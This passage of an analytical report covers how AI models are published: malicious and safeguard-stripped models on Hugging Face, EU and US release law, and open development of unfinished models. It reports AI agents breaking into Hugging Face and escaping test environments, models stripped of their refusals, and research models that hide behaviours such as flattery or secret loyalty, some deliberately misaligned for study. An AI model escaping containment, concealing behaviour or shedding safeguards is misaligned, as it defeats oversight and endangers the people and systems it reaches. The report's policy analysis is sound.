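Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this isn't the rate of malware on the hub. Düzgün looked for poisoned templates and data hidden in GGUF files. That search could miss a harmful script like the one in the false Privacy Filter, and it couldn't count repositories that Hugging Face had already disabled. The result does suggest that this technique was still rare in late November.

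### Models with their safeguards removed

The publishers of the five malicious models also all advertised them as "uncensored" or in similar terms, to attract people looking for models that don't refuse requests. Hugging Face hosts many such derivatives that contain no malware. In July 2026 it had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. That is roughly one public model in 500, and the count leaves out any whose publishers didn't use the tags.

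Hugging Face's content policy doesn't ban these models as a group. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the policy as banning content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content meant to transmit or generate malicious code. A model that answers every question can write malicious code, but so can many ordinary models, and its publisher may have intended it for fiction or medical questions. Hugging Face has to judge what the model was designed for, often with only the publisher's description as evidence.

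In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that was labelled for "offensive cyber" in its name. The same publisher's other version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards stayed up, though users must accept conditions to access it. If Hugging Face removed the first version because of its name, a publisher could comply by choosing a blander one. But Stokel-Walker also found models from other publishers that were still online and openly advertised for attacks, including one whose makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't explain why it had removed one model and left the others.

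The original developer's review is of little use for a model if somebody has since removed the refusals that the reviewers tested. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

### How much should the hub remove?

Hugging Face relies heavily on its users to find problems. Anyone can report a repository, and Hugging Face's *Moderation* says that a report opens a public discussion on the repository's page. The company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* presents this as a way for contributors and people affected by a model to help decide how it should be shared. Hugging Face can respond by measures such as making a model harder to find, asking the owner to put it behind a gate, or disabling it. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content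 Moderation* says that Hugging Face's policy also lets it act against content outside the listed categories as AI develops, with consent as "a core value".

Critics think this is too little. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the hub was "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. Hugging Face has also left up content that its policy plainly forbids. The policy bans sexual content created without explicit consent, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models made to produce sexual images of female celebrities.

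Hugging Face argues for openness on the grounds that no company can "solve AI" alone and that progress depends on sharing models and data. Security researchers also have a reason to want unrestricted models, since testing a system's defences often means attacking it. GitHub allows code useful for both attack and defence, on the grounds that publishing it helps the security community, and restricts it only in rare cases of widespread abuse. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* announced an alliance to support open models for security, whose partners include Hugging Face and its prospective owner, Nvidia. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a widely used tool for removing safeguards, says the tool merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

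These arguments are reasonable for models that refuse less. They are much weaker for a model advertised for ransomware, which the policy already appears to ban, or for sexual images of people who did not consent. Defenders can also get less restricted models through programmes that check who they are, like OpenAI's, although small open-source teams may find it hard to qualify.

The hub's size makes it hard to check everything before publication. Spending ten minutes on each of the 3.27 million public models would take about 545,000 hours, or a year's work for 300 people. But two people could review the 6,500 models tagged as having no safeguards in a year, at half an hour each, or 3,250 hours in total. They couldn't test what each model can do in that time, but they could read its description and apply the existing policy consistently.

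## What does the law treat as publication?

Hugging Face's policy applies to everyone who uploads a model, but some publishers also have legal duties. In the European Union and California, those duties mostly depend on whether other people can obtain or use the model. A demo or an API can therefore trigger them before anyone can download the weights.

### Placing a model on the EU market

The EU's AI Act attaches most of its duties to "placing on the market". The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page with the Act's definitions, defines this as first making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the EU market. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free upload can therefore count if a company makes it, but may not if a hobbyist does. The definition doesn't specify where commercial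 activity begins. It also doesn't cover datasets, which remain subject to copyright and data protection law.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model is "general-purpose". The model must have taken more than 10^23 calculations to train and must generate language, or make images or video from text. A common estimate of this number is six times the parameters times the training tokens. That gives about 1.6 × 10^21 for SmolLM2-135M, roughly a sixtieth of the threshold. A model with 7 billion parameters would cross the threshold after about 2.4 trillion tokens.

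According to the guidelines, a company places such a model on the market when it first uploads it to a public hub or repository for download in the EU. Offering it through an API, a chatbot or a phone app also counts, as does copying it onto a customer's own computers. The company that developed and uploaded the model, not the hub, is responsible for it as the "provider". The guidelines don't mention private repositories.

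Providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU also need a representative there. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

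The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so publishers have good reason to follow them.

### The exemption for research before release

The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release, according to a clause reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate clause exempts models developed and used only for scientific research.

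However, the Commission holds that a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and that providers must manage systemic risks throughout the cycle. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 calculations, and it may learn this before training ends.

These positions are compatible for a developer that intends to release its model, because it can prepare during training for duties it will have anyway. They are much harder to reconcile if the developer never plans to release the model.

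### What open publishers are excused from

Publishers of free and open-source models don't have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint an EU representative. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that these exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

The licence must let people use, change and share the model, as Apache 2.0 does. Research-only terms, like those of Meta's first LLaMA, don't meet this requirement. The publisher also has to release the weights and information about the model's design and use, and can't charge for access.

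A publisher can restrict access to a model and still keep the exemption, because the Commission accepts reasonable checks on users' identity. But the Commission treats a demand for personal data as a form of payment unless the publisher uses the data only to keep the model secure. A publisher that collects email addresses through Hugging Face's access form and then advertises to those people could lose the exemption.

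Most people who publish derivative models have no duties as providers. Under the guidelines' rough test, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the changes took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, but it could still significantly affect the model's abilities or its systemic risk, which is what the test is meant to detect. The test is therefore a poor guide for the thousands of models on Hugging Face without safeguards.

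### Enforcement and amendments in 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

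The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the office was still gathering information and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines the recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A publisher cannot do any of these to weights that others have downloaded.

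The AI Omnibus amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the amendments also ban, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content showing people without their consent. Hubs have hosted models made to generate non-consensual sexual content. But the Act distinguishes systems from models, so it is unclear whether the ban covers weights published without an app to run them.

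### Deployment in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer deploys such a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Sharing a model doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to have others help develop or evaluate it.

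The developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys the model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved. The developer doesn't need the state's permission to release the model.

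SB 53 has separate rules for internal use. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models (Pistillo 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). They must also regularly send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law, including its definition of deployment, the report it requires at release and its separate treatment of internal use. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

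### Proposals in Congress and rules in China

Three federal proposals would go further, but none is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act addresses release most directly, as it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but would not create binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could examine a model well before its release. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

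China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers who offer no such service. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must be registered with the authorities. A chatbot demo open to the Chinese public is a service, but the measures don't specify whether a file of weights is one. A company that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot with them has duties of its own.

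### One model in four steps

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a language model with 2 × 10^26 calculations. It uploads a checkpoint to a private repository, shares it with ten partners (some in Europe), opens a public demo, and finally publishes the weights under Apache 2.0.

| Step | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | Not yet on the market, but the Commission expects notification and risk management already | Not deployed, though the rules on internal use apply |
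| Ten partners | Probably on the market if a European partner can build on it; unclear if the partners only test it | Deployed if the partners use it in their own work; not if they mainly evaluate it |
| Public demo | On the market if Europeans can use it | Deployed, so the transparency report is due |
| Public weights | Already on the market; existing duties continue | Already deployed; no new report unless the model has changed substantially |

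From January, the answers under New York's law would be much the same as under California's. If the company offered the demo to the public in China, it would have duties there from the third step.

The second step is the hardest to classify. Under the EU guidelines, the first supply of a model to a company that will build on it counts as publication, while the Act exempts testing before release. A partner may build on the model and test it at the same time, for example by trying it in its own customer service for a month. In California, the classification depends on the "primary purpose". A written agreement could help to establish that this was testing, but the claim is weaker if the partner keeps using the model after the test.

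Once the company takes the last step and publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, yet neither law clearly requires anything new at that point. Both attach their main duties to the first release in any form, which was the demo at the latest. The Commission does say that providers should assess risks more thoroughly before key decisions, and publishing weights should surely count as one. In California, a report written for the demo could still formally satisfy the law even if it relied on filters that people who download the weights can remove.

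A smaller company with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens would be far below California's threshold, but its model would count as general-purpose in the EU. On a literal reading, the company couldn't use the open-source exemption during the demo because the weights wouldn't be public yet. It would have to provide the full documentation for a few weeks and then be exempt. The Commission may not insist on this, but the guidelines don't address it.

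The definitions also don't say what happens if someone makes the private repository public by mistake. The model becomes available, but the company could argue that it never supplied it. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a separate EU directive on product liability lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether that argument should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the release.

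### Risks before publication

Critics argue that a law triggered by release comes too late, because a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a research model meant only for internal use had the broadest confirmed role, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). In September, Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a test. Companies may also use unreleased models for months. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for half a year before its release, and that developers increasingly use unreleased models to build their successors.

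The Commission replies that the Act already covers these risks. It told Soares that a provider's duties last from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its guidelines also treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to its services or affect people's rights. According to a recital (an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), systems used to carry out research generally remain covered unless they were made solely for scientific research. On this reading, the Act could well cover a programming assistant that staff use every day.

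The reply is weaker for an experimental model that escapes during a test. Such a model isn't essential to any service, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release. The Act also covers a company's "own use" of AI systems. Pistillo considers this as one way to bring internal deployment within the Act's scope, but the "own use" definition doesn't mention models on their own. Gori told Soares that people still disagree about what the AI Office can do about a model that its developer is only testing.

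The Commission evidently thinks some of these incidents are covered. It has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

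Release still has advantages as a trigger. Regulators can see when it happens, and developers don't need a legal file for every failed experiment. California keeps these advantages by tying the public report to deployment and giving internal use its own rules. That seems sounder than stretching the word "market" to cover a model nobody outside the company can obtain. But California relies on companies to assess their own internal risks, and only the largest developers have to do so.

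## How much unfinished work is public, and should it be?

A few legal duties begin before release, but otherwise developers decide how much unfinished work to show. Nobody has counted how much is public. Publishers on Hugging Face don't have to say whether a model is finished, so researchers estimate from download counts, upload histories and surveys.

### Three million models, most of them hardly used

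In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models. By the end of July there were 2.96 million, according to a summary of the summer report in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. The fall report gives more than 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). (The hub's own documentation puts the number of Spaces above 2 million.)

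A few models account for most of the use. In the spring report, the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, had 49.6% of all downloads. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that in the summer, about 44,000 repositories, or 1.5%, had 99.2% of downloads, while the other 2.9 million shared less than 1%.

The reports give different figures for how many models go almost unused. The spring report says that about half had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and the summer report says 85.6%. New models can't explain the difference. If half of 2 million models had fewer than 200 downloads, and so did every model added by July, the share would be only about two thirds. Hugging Face has probably changed how it counts.

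A low download count also doesn't mean a model is unfinished. A student's exercise, an abandoned experiment and a good model for a language with few speakers can all have 50 downloads.

Hugging Face reports that developers with no company or university affiliation accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Much of their work is compressing and adapting other people's models. AI agents now publish too. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as agents created about one in seven new repositories, according to 凤凰网. The figure doesn't show how many of those repositories a person looked at before publication.

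### Development on GitHub, distribution on Hugging Face

The best evidence about how projects divide their work between sites comes from Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025), in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*. From the 726,094 models on Hugging Face in June 2024, they selected language models with at least 10,000 downloads. They then looked for a GitHub repository with the code or other material used to train each one.

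This search gives a rough idea of how often any development work is public. The researchers found a suitable GitHub repository for 904 of 1,639 popular language models, or about 55%, though they could have missed some repositories with unrelated names. The share is probably lower for less popular models. In a random sample of 50 models that had a GitHub link, 22% had no training material behind the link, and all of those had fewer than 10,000 downloads.

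The 904 models came from 325 GitHub repositories, and the researchers treated all the models from one repository as a family. They collected about 140,000 saved changes from GitHub and 17,000 from Hugging Face, divided each family's history into two-week periods, and checked whether both sites were active in the same periods. Two researchers sorted 50 families by hand to develop the categories. One of them sorted another 127, and a script sorted the rest. They ended up with eight patterns:

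| Pattern | Activity on the two sites | Share of families |
|---|---|---|
| Disperse | Irregular and only partly overlapping, often continuing on Hugging Face after GitHub goes quiet | 39.4% |
| Sparse | A few short, partly overlapping bursts with long gaps | 15.4% |
| Rare | Very little on one site, but always in the same period as work on the other | 14.2% |
| Rare disjoint | Very little on one site, and never in the same period | About 9% |
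| Frequent | Regular on both sites and always overlapping | 2.5% |
| Dense partial | One scattered phase and one well-coordinated phase, in either order | 1.5% |
| Intermittent | Irregular, but always overlapping | About 18%, together with sporadic disjoint |
| Sporadic disjoint | Irregular and never overlapping | Included in the row above |

Work started on GitHub in 56% of families, and activity on Hugging Face followed after an average of 15.82 days. In the 20.9% that started on Hugging Face, activity on GitHub followed after 22.35 days. The rest started on both at about the same time. The delays ranged from less than a day in the frequent pattern to 127 days in the sporadic disjoint one. Older families were also less coordinated. The disperse pattern made up 15.5% of recent families and 60% of mature ones.

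The researchers caution that they measured only timing. If a developer fixes a bug on GitHub and corrects a spelling mistake on Hugging Face two weeks later, they count the second change as a response to the first. They therefore call their results a lower bound on the real lack of coordination, which is only partly right because many changes on one site don't need a counterpart on the other.

They found this when they read 80 GitHub changes from periods when a model family's Hugging Face pages had been inactive for at least three months. Most were changes such as tidying code, which doesn't affect the published model. They considered others to be neglected corrections, including a fix to how FastChat splits text into tokens for ChatGLM2. This is a weak example because FastChat is a tool for running many developers' models, including ChatGLM2, so the fix didn't necessarily require new weights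 from FastChat's own team.

The Arabic language model AraBERT is a better example. On 12 March 2020, its developers corrected a setting on GitHub that controlled the number of training steps. They uploaded a new weights file to Hugging Face on 7 July without saying whether it included the correction. Users couldn't tell whether their copy of the model was faulty, either before the upload or after it.

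Ajibode and colleagues report a strong correlation between larger teams and poorer coordination, but this conclusion needs more support. Their figures show a median of 48.5 GitHub contributors for families in the frequent pattern and 5 for those in the disperse pattern, which suggests the opposite.

### What names and documents tell users

A user who wants to know whether a model is a draft will probably look at its name first. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2025), Ajibode and colleagues found 148 naming practices among 52,227 language models. In 40.87% of cases where a publisher changed the weights, neither the version name nor the documentation reflected the change. Some publishers distinguished major from minor versions, as software developers do, but the two kinds of release didn't differ significantly in what had changed.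 A model called "v2" may therefore be a complete retraining or a small repair.

To find out why documentation is so patchy, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use Hugging Face models in their own software (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026). The publishers cited time pressure and technical complexity as reasons for incomplete documentation. Publishers and users rely on the same documents but disagree about where the important details belong in them.

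Only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users trace a model's ancestry further back than the model it was directly made from. If someone compresses a draft and someone else trains the compressed version further, most users of the final model would probably not discover that it began as a draft.

The two groups also want different improvements. Publishers expect the most benefit from tools that make releasing a model easier, while users want better documentation and a clearer record of what each model depends on. A hub that asked publishers to do more checking would add work to a process they say they need made easier.

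These are the views of a small and unusual group. The researchers invited 697 publishers, of whom about 7% replied, and 1,838 users, of whom about 5% replied. They could invite only people with a public email address, which they found for 5,981 of 90,351 publishers. Nearly two thirds of the publishers who replied release between one and five models a year, so the results are weak evidence about the largest laboratories.

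### What the public record leaves out

None of these figures covers private work. A laboratory that trains 200 models, publishes one and keeps the rest in private repositories looks the same as a laboratory that trained only one. Public histories can also be incomplete, because publishers can squash their commits, upload everything at once or delete a repository.

Work that looks public may have been private when it was done. Ajibode and colleagues note that their GitHub dates mark when a repository began, which may be long before outsiders could see it. They found that more than three quarters of 39 Microsoft models started on GitHub. In an informal conversation at a conference, one of the researchers learned that Microsoft reviews models internally several times before putting them on Hugging Face. This might explain why the models reached Hugging Face later, but the evidence is a single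 conversation.

Finished releases also leave out much of the development work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. Developers of about half of the leading models on Hugging Face don't disclose what hardware they used for training, according to 凤凰网. Most development work by large companies therefore seems to stay private, though nobody can say what percentage.

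### What researchers learn from unfinished models

Some projects publish their intermediate work deliberately, mainly so that other people can study how models learn. In 2023, the non-profit research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints of each of its 16 Pythia language models. Pythia consists of two sets of eight models, each ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order, so a researcher can find out what text a model had been trained on by any checkpoint and compare it with a larger or smaller model at the same point.

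In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) studied memorisation by giving models the beginnings of passages from the training text and checking whether they continued them word for word. A passage's position in the training run made little difference to whether it was memorised, though the researchers had suspected it would matter. A developer therefore can't protect a sensitive document by placing it early or late. The researchers still suggested placing such documents early, so that the developer can test a partly trained model and stop if it has memorised them.

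The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has published checkpoints, training data and code for its OLMo models since 2024. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. They trained both to follow instructions, and the checkpoint that started with more training did over 2% worse on several standard tests. Outsiders couldn't have made this comparison, or learned that the earlier checkpoint was a better starting point, if only the final weights had been public.

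These findings are good evidence that intermediate checkpoints are useful, but a developer can wait until after a review to publish them. It can finish training, test the final model and some earlier checkpoints, and then release the whole series together. Testing all 2,464 Pythia checkpoints equally thoroughly would be impractical, but a reviewer could concentrate on the final ones and any that behave unexpectedly.

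### Marin's public experiments

Marin, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, develops its models in public. A researcher first opens a page on GitHub that explains the idea and what the experiment should show. The researcher then submits the code, and others can comment on it before the experiment runs. During training, anyone can follow the measurements on a public website. The results go back on the original page, whether or not the idea worked.

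This procedure makes it harder to change the purpose of an experiment after seeing the results. It also saves other groups from repeating failures that a normal paper would leave out. For example, Marin's team saw repeated sudden jumps in error while training a model with 32 billion parameters. They tried several remedies and eventually changed the model's design partway through the run. Their account of the run explains what failed as well as what worked.

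Researchers would also benefit from seeing the failed attempts of the largest companies, which can afford experiments that nobody else can. But no study has compared open projects like Marin with similar private ones, so it is unclear whether working in public produces better models or more reliable research. Marin could simply attract people who would have been careful anyway.

### Models that are flawed on purpose

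Safety researchers sometimes publish models that they have deliberately made worse. They call them "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists use to study disease. Publishing them lets different groups test their methods on the same flawed model and compare the results.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary models on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as medicine, finance or dangerous sports. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions as well, in up to 40% of cases. The effect also appeared in models with as few as 500 million parameters, which a university group can study without expensive computers.

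A separate Hugging Face account called "ModelOrganismsForEM" hosts the models, and their names include descriptions such as "bad-medical-advice". A person who finds one through a search can hardly mistake it for a medical assistant. The warning is less reliable if someone else compresses the model and uploads it under a new name.

A clear label can also interfere with the research. *AuditBench* (2026) presents 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, that they don't disclose when asked. Researchers use them to test whether an auditor can find the behaviour. The test is worthless if a model's name reveals the behaviour, so organisers of a blind test have to give the auditor an unlabelled copy and keep the answers elsewhere. They can still state on the public page that the model has a deliberate flaw, without naming it.

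The risk from these models seems small. Someone who wants a model that gives bad medical advice can make one cheaply from any open-weight model. The main danger is that somebody uses one by mistake, which a label can largely prevent. A model organism with dangerous knowledge of biology would be riskier, because a label wouldn't stop anyone from misusing it.

### The case against publishing drafts

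Critics of open development worry that people will use unreviewed versions as if they were finished, and this does happen. In 2026, thousands of people a month were still downloading a copy of WizardLM-2 from a page that doesn't mention the missing safety test. AraBERT's users had the same problem with an ordinary technical fault. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so if a laboratory publishes a draft and corrects it two months later, the draft may get most of the attention.

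Download counts can't show how serious the problem is. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) traced 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models over five years. It treats downloads as a stand-in for use, since a download doesn't show whether anyone put the model into a product. The count doesn't distinguish a researcher comparing 154 checkpoints from a company building a chatbot on the wrong one.

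Open development also reveals a developer's methods. Competitors can see which ideas worked and avoid paying for the ones that didn't. This mostly benefits the public, but it gives companies a strong reason to keep their work private. The loss might be smaller than companies fear, because the leading open models match the best closed ones after two to five months, according to 凤凰网. But a lead of a few months can be worth a lot of money.

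The argument that publishers can't recall a draft is strongest when no finished version exists. Once a developer has reviewed and published a final model, its earlier checkpoints usually add little danger because they are less capable. They may lack the final model's safety training, but people with the final weights can remove that training. But a developer who publishes each checkpoint during training may release a dangerous ability before anyone has tested for it.

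The case against publishing drafts is even stronger for datasets than for models. An early model is generally a weaker version of the final one, but an early dataset often contains material the publisher intends to remove, such as passwords, medical records or illegal images. Other people can copy this material directly. A project that wants to work in public can publish the code that collects and filters its data, and keep the data private until someone has checked it.

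### Labels, separate accounts and risk limits

Few people think developers should publish everything or nothing, so most disagreements about open development are about the conditions for publishing unfinished work. The simplest condition is a clear label, like the one on the separate repository for SmolLM2-135M's intermediate checkpoints. Because those checkpoints have their own repository, someone who loads the ordinary model by name can't get an early one by accident.

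Research on names and documentation supports labeling unfinished work where users can't miss it. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 37.5% of users rated documentation critical when choosing a model, so a warning that appears only in the model card may not reach the others. A warning in the repository's name would reach more people. Hugging Face could also add a "draft" setting that shows up in search results and makes the loading software print a warning. Nobody appears to have tested how much difference such labels make.

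Developers can also publish drafts from a separate account. This helps protect the official releases, but it probably does less to signal to users that a model is a draft. Only 12.5% of the users surveyed considered it critical that a model came from a known organisation, so many people may not notice which of a laboratory's two accounts they are using. A name that describes the account's contents, like "ModelOrganismsForEM", is better than one like "lab-dev".

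Labels and accounts address mistakes but do nothing about deliberate misuse. To address that, a project needs to limit what it develops in public. It could base the limit on the amount of computation used in training, which it can calculate before training starts. The largest Pythia model took roughly 2 × 10^22 calculations (six times 12 billion parameters times 300 billion tokens), about a fifth of the EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. A project could train models of that size in public and keep larger ones private until they pass a review.

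Such a limit would not affect most of the hub. Among models of known size, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on the genomes of human viruses could be more dangerous than a much larger one trained on web pages, and a derivative model can gain a dangerous skill with very little extra training. The project would therefore also have to exclude some kinds of data, whatever the size of the model.

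A limit based on tested abilities would be more accurate, but it is hard to apply during a public run because the test comes after the model has acquired the ability. The project could delay publication by a few checkpoints, test each one privately, and stop publishing when a score comes close to the limit. With a checkpoint every day and a three-day test, outsiders would be three days behind. They could still follow nearly everything Marin's visitors can, and the developers would have a chance to keep a dangerous checkpoint private.
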